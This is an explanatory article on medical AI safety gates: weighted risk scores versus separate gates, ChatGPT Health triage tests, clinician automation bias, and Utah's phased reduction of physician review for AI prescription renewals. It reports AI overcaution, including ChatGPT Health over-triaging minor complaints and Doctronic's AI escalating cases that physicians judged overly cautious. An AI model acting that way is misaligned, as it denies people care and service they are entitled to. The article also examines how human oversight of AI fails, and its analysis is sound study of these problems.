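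Suppose the warfarin software gives an overdue blood test a weight of 0.45, a risky drug combination 0.30 and an unfamiliar kind of patient 0.25, and pauses when the total reaches 0.6. If the overdue test is the only warning, the total is 0.45 and the software renews the prescription. The weights and threshold come from an example Zabolotnii found in one vendor's documentation for screening messages. In that example, a message with an 85% probability of asking for someone's login details would score only 0.38 and get through.

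Zabolotnii proves that when each warning is either on or off, the two approaches make the same decision on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. This is because any single warning is then enough to reach the threshold, whereas if the threshold is higher than one of the weights, a case with only that warning will go through. The warfarin software would need a threshold of 0.25 or less, which would make its score equivalent to a set of separate conditions.

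Zabolotnii tested the idea on software agents that write code, using 174 constructed cases. The score with the vendor's settings let through 56 of the 63 faults it should have blocked, while the gates let through none. But a score with weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight matched the gates exactly, so the experiment shows that the vendor's settings were bad, not that scores can't work. Another company's model then wrote 124 new cases without access to the gates. Both the gates and the tuned score let through 35 of 79 faults, because neither had a detector for them.

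Scores can be useful because several mild warnings may together justify a pause that none would justify alone. Under Zabolotnii's proposal, a score can trigger extra checks, but neither a score nor high confidence can override a failed gate. In a medical example, an agent preparing a medication order has an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs. It must refresh the list and then wait for a qualified clinician's approval, which lapses if the order or the record changes.

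Each gate also adds false stops. If a system has ten gates and each wrongly stops 2% of sound outputs, independently of the others, together they stop 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Zabolotnii warns that a system that stops by default can cause harm through delayed care, denied service and unequal access to scarce reviewers. Under the proposal, if no reviewer can answer by the deadline, the system must defer or stop and must never approve the action itself. For a patient on warfarin, deferring or stopping is safe only if the hospital has already arranged an interim supply or another default. None of the tests involved patients or measured the harm caused by stopping.

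### Sixty cases for ChatGPT Health

A consumer health chatbot has no reviewer to pass cases to, so the closest it can come to pausing is to tell the user to see a doctor or go to an emergency department. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested how well it judged urgency. They published the study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), in *Nature Medicine* in February.

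They wrote 30 scenarios and made two versions of each. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. Half of the 60 cases had one right answer, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring answers. The team then put each case to the chatbot in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. That made 960 responses, half of them to cases with one right answer:

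| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies. All 33 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack (28) and diabetic ketoacidosis (5). In one asthma response, the chatbot described the raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but noted that the patient was still speaking in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, as saying that the problem lay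 in cases with an "element of time".

Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot's unnecessary advice for minor complaints was to do things like book an appointment, not to go to the emergency room. The chatbot was too cautious in 95% of responses about minor complaints when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it also had objective findings. The extra findings didn't reduce missed emergencies.

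Reassurance from friends or family affected the chatbot's advice in borderline cases. When someone had played down the symptoms, 13.3% of responses gave different advice from the chatbot's answer to the basic version, compared with 3.3% when nobody had. The team found no significant effect of race or gender, but the study was too small to rule out an important difference.

Stated confidence didn't help identify the mistakes. In the published peer-review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even that small gap seems to come from some cases being easier than others, since confidence didn't predict which responses to the same case were right.

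### An erratic crisis banner

ChatGPT Health also has a more explicit trigger, a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each scenario and 16 variations of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

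In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts only weakly support this. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had identified a suicide method, 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to a patient with passive thoughts. All 23 came from a single scenario. Ramaswamy and colleagues also told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. There is much stronger evidence that the banner is unreliable.

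The banner is separate from the written answer, so the chatbot may still give good advice when the banner is missing. Among the psychiatric cases with one right level of urgency, the chatbot under-triaged the case in only 1 of 64 responses. But a user in danger might miss a line in a long answer that they would have noticed in a banner.

### Objections to the test, and retests

The journal's reviewers questioned how far the results apply to real users. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the clinicians' tidy descriptions resembled what consumers type, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911. Another objected that the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, and that the emergencies covered only two conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had no data on actual use and reframed the study as a stress test. They argued that the chatbot was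 unlikely to perform better with incomplete messages than with complete ones.

They also added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across these and the first two conditions, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, though this figure depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose. The second reviewer added that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, since most of the variations made little difference, and the team agreed.

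OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined part of this objection by giving the 60 basic cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

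| Message | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |

ChatGPT Health had missed one of these four basic cases, so the 51.6% in the original study can't be compared directly with the first row. In the retest, all the errors with the original wording and letters came from the asthma case without test results.

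Free text seems to more than double the errors on the rewritten cases, but much of the increase may come from how the answers were scored. When a diabetic patient described only symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two other language models had to assign this advice one of four letters, and they often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who audited a sample considered such advice safe, and also doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Free text can also reduce errors. With a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely.

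Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore make a good case against treating 51.6% as a general failure rate for health chatbots. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested the kind of model it uses, not the product itself. They also compared separate answers instead of rescoring the same ones, so they can't fully distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

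Tests of other models still find missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT, the best of three chatbots, gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 answers that called for one.

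Making chatbots less cautious may lead them to miss more emergencies. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models recognised only 13.4% of the cases that people could manage at home. A prompt that imitated how experienced people recognise familiar situations raised this to 29.8%, but the share of missed emergencies rose from zero to 2%. There were only two emergency cases, so the increase might be chance. If it is real, whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common emergencies are among the people who ask.

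Many chatbots try to ask before they decide. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, 37% of free-text answers to the rewritten cases contained a question for the patient, and 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. The test ended after one message, so the chatbots got no answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving the chatbots scripted replies and scoring the advice that follows, which would show whether asking leads to better decisions.

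## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Sending a case to a human reviewer makes the patient safer only if the reviewer notices the AI's error. In the formula for weighing a pause, *c* is the probability that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and the examples used an invented value of 60%. Researchers can study the real value by showing clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

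### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six cases.

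Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The score averages all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered ones, physicians did about 28 points worse on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the research, notes that everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

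In an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

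Later studies confirm that wrong advice misleads inexperienced readers, but they disagree about experienced ones. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents fictional breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The accuracy of more advanced residents hardly changed. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easier to spot than Dratsch's wrong ratings. The junior residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, but often followed them anyway.

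In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was none in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

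Experience gave much less protection when the AI missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, but there is no mark to examine when the AI misses a cancer.

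*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) compared no advice, good advice and bad advice, which most of these experiments didn't do. 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

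| Reviewers and task | No AI | Correct or unaltered advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians, written cases | n/a | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Radiologists rating mammograms, least experienced | n/a | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists rating mammograms, most experienced | n/a | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents choosing the next step, junior | n/a | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents choosing the next step, advanced | n/a | 90.7% | 89.3% |
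| 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| 10 breast screening readers, cancers the AI missed | 71% | n/a | 39% |

These figures are poor estimates of *c* in a working hospital because no patient's care depended on the answers and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who opens a case and sees the AI's diagnosis of "pneumonia" starts by looking for signs of pneumonia. Reviewers can also anchor on their own first impression. Goh and colleagues, whose trial of GPT-4 is discussed below, suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice because it contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

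Some of the effect has little to do with machines. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

Reviewers can also miss the AI's errors without time pressure. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a time limit in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, with 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

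Reviewers also miss errors because they see only what the AI has collected. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is one of the best results for any review gate, probably because clinicians can compare a note with their own memory of the conversation. A pharmacist who approves a warfarin dose from an AI's summary of the record has no such memory, so if the summary leaves out a new antibiotic, the dose looks right. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

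### One error every two days

If an AI system makes one error in 200 outputs and a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day, the reviewer encounters an error every two days on average and none on about 61% of days. Over 20 working days, the reviewer checks 2,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong on average.

If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs, as in the earlier examples, they make 6 justified objections and about 100 unjustified ones in the month. The reviewer gradually learns that objecting is usually a mistake. A colleague who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time, so the hospital can't identify them from the approval record.

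Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss things. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

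The AI was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, which are 100 and 60 times the rate of one in 200. If reviewers of AI advice miss more when errors are rare, as radiologists do with rare findings, they will catch an even smaller share of errors in practice than in these experiments, unless real errors are easier to spot.

### Warnings, explanations and first impressions

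The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a second trial by the Pakistani group. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

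That is roughly half the loss in the first trial, although the two trials used different models. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light is also as much a second AI check as a way to make people more careful. It works when the other models detect the error, and errors planted by researchers may be easier for them to detect than mistakes that all the models share. At Penda Health, about a third of visits with a green light for treatment still had treatment errors.

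AI explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | Gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
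|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists diagnosed the most cases correctly when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Some of the gain probably came from the AI's own accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a single diagnosis. The ranked list, which should have encouraged radiologists to consider alternatives, made them much more likely to accept a wrong first choice.

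Other studies of explanations conflict. In Jabbour's trial, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a gain that could easily be chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and only to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced it. By contrast, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* found that similar highlighting roughly halved automation bias, from 36.1% to about 17% of cases with deliberately wrong advice. That study had only six radiologists, all at one centre.

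Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it shows clinicians something they can check easily. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can judge a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This is a good reason to show a reviewer the abnormal blood test before the proposed dose, but Sánchez presents the idea as a hypothesis that the trials did not test. The approach also has a limit, since Taib's readers did worse when the software failed to mark a cancer.

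Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's should reduce anchoring on the AI. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that radiologists can do their usual systematic search if they see the software's marks only afterwards. Sánchez also recommends the practice, but says nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnosis.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that reviewers can still rely too much on the AI even when they record their own answer first. Residents rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. When they then changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. Agreement from the AI may have reassured them without making them look again. Still, recording a first answer lets a hospital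 count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, which it can't do if they see the AI's answer from the start.

### Test cases, second readers and workload

A hospital can plant known errors among the real outputs to keep reviewers alert. With two planted errors a day among 100 outputs, the reviewer in the example would meet 2.5 errors a day instead of 0.5. Forty planted errors a month would also let the hospital estimate *c* to within about 15 percentage points. Evans and colleagues showed that planting cases in ordinary work is feasible and reveals misses that would otherwise go uncounted. But they deliberately planted too few to change how common cancer seemed, so their study does not show whether planting makes reviewers more alert. A hospital would have to ensure that a planted order never reached a patient.

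A second reader catches some errors and makes a few new ones. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers, and they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. A reader can correct a false alarm by judging an existing mark but has to search the whole image again to find a missed cancer.

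The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. Accounting for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a human had. Telling them who had read the image first raised corrections from 13.6% to 19.1% of cases, and such a label is easy to add. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

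The evidence for limiting reviewers' workloads is only indirect. Sánchez cites evidence that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but a hospital can't work out from this where to set the limit. It can still rule out some workloads by arithmetic. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note. At that pace, 100 notes would take seven and a half hours, so a reviewer with other duties would have to skim.

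Some designs take up readers' time without a clear benefit. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none, although the images with more marks may also have been harder to read.

### Would the AI do better alone?

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are stronger than GPT-4, so the gap between physicians using a model and the model alone may now be wider if physicians still use them in the same way.

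The formula for weighing a pause also shows when a reviewer improves on the AI. If the delay does no harm and all mistakes count equally, the reviewer has to fix more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. With *p* as the AI's error rate and *f* as the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils, this means

*p·c* > (1 − *p*)·*f*

If the AI is right 92% of the time and the reviewer fixes 60% of its errors, the review lowers overall accuracy once the reviewer spoils more than about 5% of the AI's right answers. If the AI errs once in 200 outputs, that limit falls to 0.3%, or one right answer in about 330. So as AI improves, an imperfect reviewer becomes more likely to do harm. But if wrongly rejecting a dose only delays treatment briefly and wrongly approving one causes a bleed, the reviewer can wrongly reject many more doses before the review does more harm than good.

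On some narrow tasks, an AI system can work without a human check. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

One reply is that written cases overstate the AI's ability, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. Another is that people and AI sometimes work well together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44%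 less reading to do. Neither result shows that the human improved on the AI, because that would require a comparison group with AI alone.

A large British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating what the human reviewers added. It used past mammograms from about 45,600 women and replaced the second of the two usual readers with Google's AI. Pairs of human readers then settled the disputed cases, as they would in a clinic. Google staff took part in the study.

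The human readers who settled these cases spared about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall, raising the share of women without cancer whom the process correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors found 80 of these cancers only later, between screening rounds or at the next one, so acting on the AI's advice might have led to earlier treatment. The readers avoided about 41 false alarms for every cancer on which they overruled the AI. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary recall does compared with a later diagnosis.

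The 93 cases also complicate the argument that people contribute context. Three-quarters of these women had earlier mammograms for comparison, and in about two-thirds of those cases the readers said the earlier images had changed their decision. Those images may have helped persuade them that a cancer was harmless. However, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, so a reader who saw nothing suspicious at the mark was often right about that spot.

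Human reviewers may recognise when one patient is unlike those the AI learned from, as defenders of human review also argue, but they are much less likely to recognise that a system performs badly in general. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have calculated those rates because they saw one alert at a time. Giving the system more authority would have been worse, but the remedy was to check its results across thousands of patients.

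The remaining argument for human review is that somebody must answer to the patient for a decision. This matters to the public. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that human oversight was the most common concern in about 6,500 Reddit posts about the risks of AI in health care. Dratsch also thinks accountability improves review, and told Imaging Technology News (2023) that automation bias may decrease when users feel responsible for their own decisions.

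Fear of blame can push a reviewer to follow the AI. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to order follow-up for an aneurysm the software had marked, even if they doubted it was there, because of possible legal consequences.

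## When can a review step be relaxed?

One way to limit the amount of human review is to check every output at first and fewer once the system has been shown to be reliable. Utah has written this plan into agreements with companies whose AI systems renew prescriptions. The agreements are public, and so are some early results from the first company, Doctronic.

### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

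Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a network of physicians who see patients by video. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic's AI needed an exemption. All three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, so it is the final version despite its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions within the agreed limits. Patients kept their right to sue, and either the AI office or the company could end the arrangement at any time.

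A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. Doctronic looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
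4. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
5. If the answers fit its guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

The two prescription checks handle failure differently. A conflict in Surescripts sends the patient to a clinician, but if the software can't read the photograph or match the name, the patient gets a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label and two tablets left would have to find another way to get more.

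The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including vitamins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. Warfarin is not on the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum names as drugs for which recent blood tests can affect the decision to renew.

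Part 3B of the agreement's Schedule B sets the escalation rules. A pharmacist can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. The software must also hand over a case when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. The agreement does not give the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell from it which patients the AI should refer.

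### Three phases

Part 3C reduces the physician's role in three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The AI moves from A2 to A3 on the A0 to A4 authority scale when phase two begins.

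Utah has changed its criteria for ending phase one. The signed agreement set the target at 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of late October 2026, describes the old target as 250 prescriptions in total and the new one as 250 prescriptions in each medication group. Each group now advances separately, and only with the office's approval.

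Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to check every case. The office's list of contract changes does not include a reduction.

Reviewing a prescription after the AI issues it protects some patients better than others. If the AI wrongly renews a blood pressure tablet, a physician who notices two days later can usually phone the patient and correct the mistake. The same delay could be too long for a patient who is bleeding on apixaban. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, although the state has told the medical board that they must happen soon after the AI issues the prescription.

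### Stricter terms for psychiatric drugs

Utah's second agreement lets the company Legion Health renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety (*Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, TechRepublic, April 2026). According to a Utah Department of Commerce summary, Legion's AI must immediately pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person.

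These rules are much easier to test than Doctronic's thresholds, because a tester can pose as a pregnant patient and see whether the AI stops. But the rules still depend on what the patient reveals. Someone who is becoming manic may feel unusually well and tell the AI that the drug is working perfectly.

Legion must also meet numerical targets. The Doctronic agreement sets none, though it requires the company to report how often physicians agree with its AI. The AI office has since also set targets for its "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI can begin a treatment. In one of these pilots, Nolla Health treats mild acne with creams and gels.

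| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Above 98% | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed hard stops |
| Reviewed afterwards | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly reviews |
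| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Above 99% | No figure given |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

In the care pathway pilots, a severe adverse event or critical system failure also immediately restores full physician review. Without such a rule, a system that passed its early tests could keep its authority after it began to fail.

### What 250 cases can prove

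Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. An AI that makes 12 errors per 1,000 renewals (*p* = 1.2%) would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in the 250 cases. The usual convention is to treat any error rate up to about 1.2% as compatible with the result.

| Cases checked without an error | True error rate could be as high as |
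|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases. Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the harm an error could cause. It might be excellent for an allergy tablet, but three wrong renewals in every 1,000 could be far too many for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

Legion's first-stage target of above 98% agreement on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, and its second-stage target of above 99% on 1,000 requests allows at most nine. If Legion only just passed, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second.

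These figures hold only if the sample resembles later patients. Doctronic's original total of 250 would have averaged little more than one prescription for each of the 192 drugs. With enough blood pressure renewals in the sample, the AI could have been allowed to renew apixaban without review even if no one had checked an apixaban case. Counting each medication group separately is an improvement, but the agreement's anti-clotting class contains five drugs, one of them aspirin. If that class is one of the groups, 250 prescriptions would average 50 for each drug, and 50 renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

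Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the evidence slightly, because three prescriptions for one patient provide less information than three for different patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI has missed a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three wrong, and if the patient is otherwise healthy, all three may be easy to get right.

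The monthly checks in phase three are better at measuring long-term performance than at catching problems early. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals a month and ten are wrong. If physicians check a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that they see none of the ten. Checking 10% lowers this to about 35%. After six months at 5%, they would very probably have seen at least one error, but 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal. Physicians could find problems sooner by checking more of the renewals that involve riskier drugs or recent software changes.

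### The first five months

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

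| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second did not | 43 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

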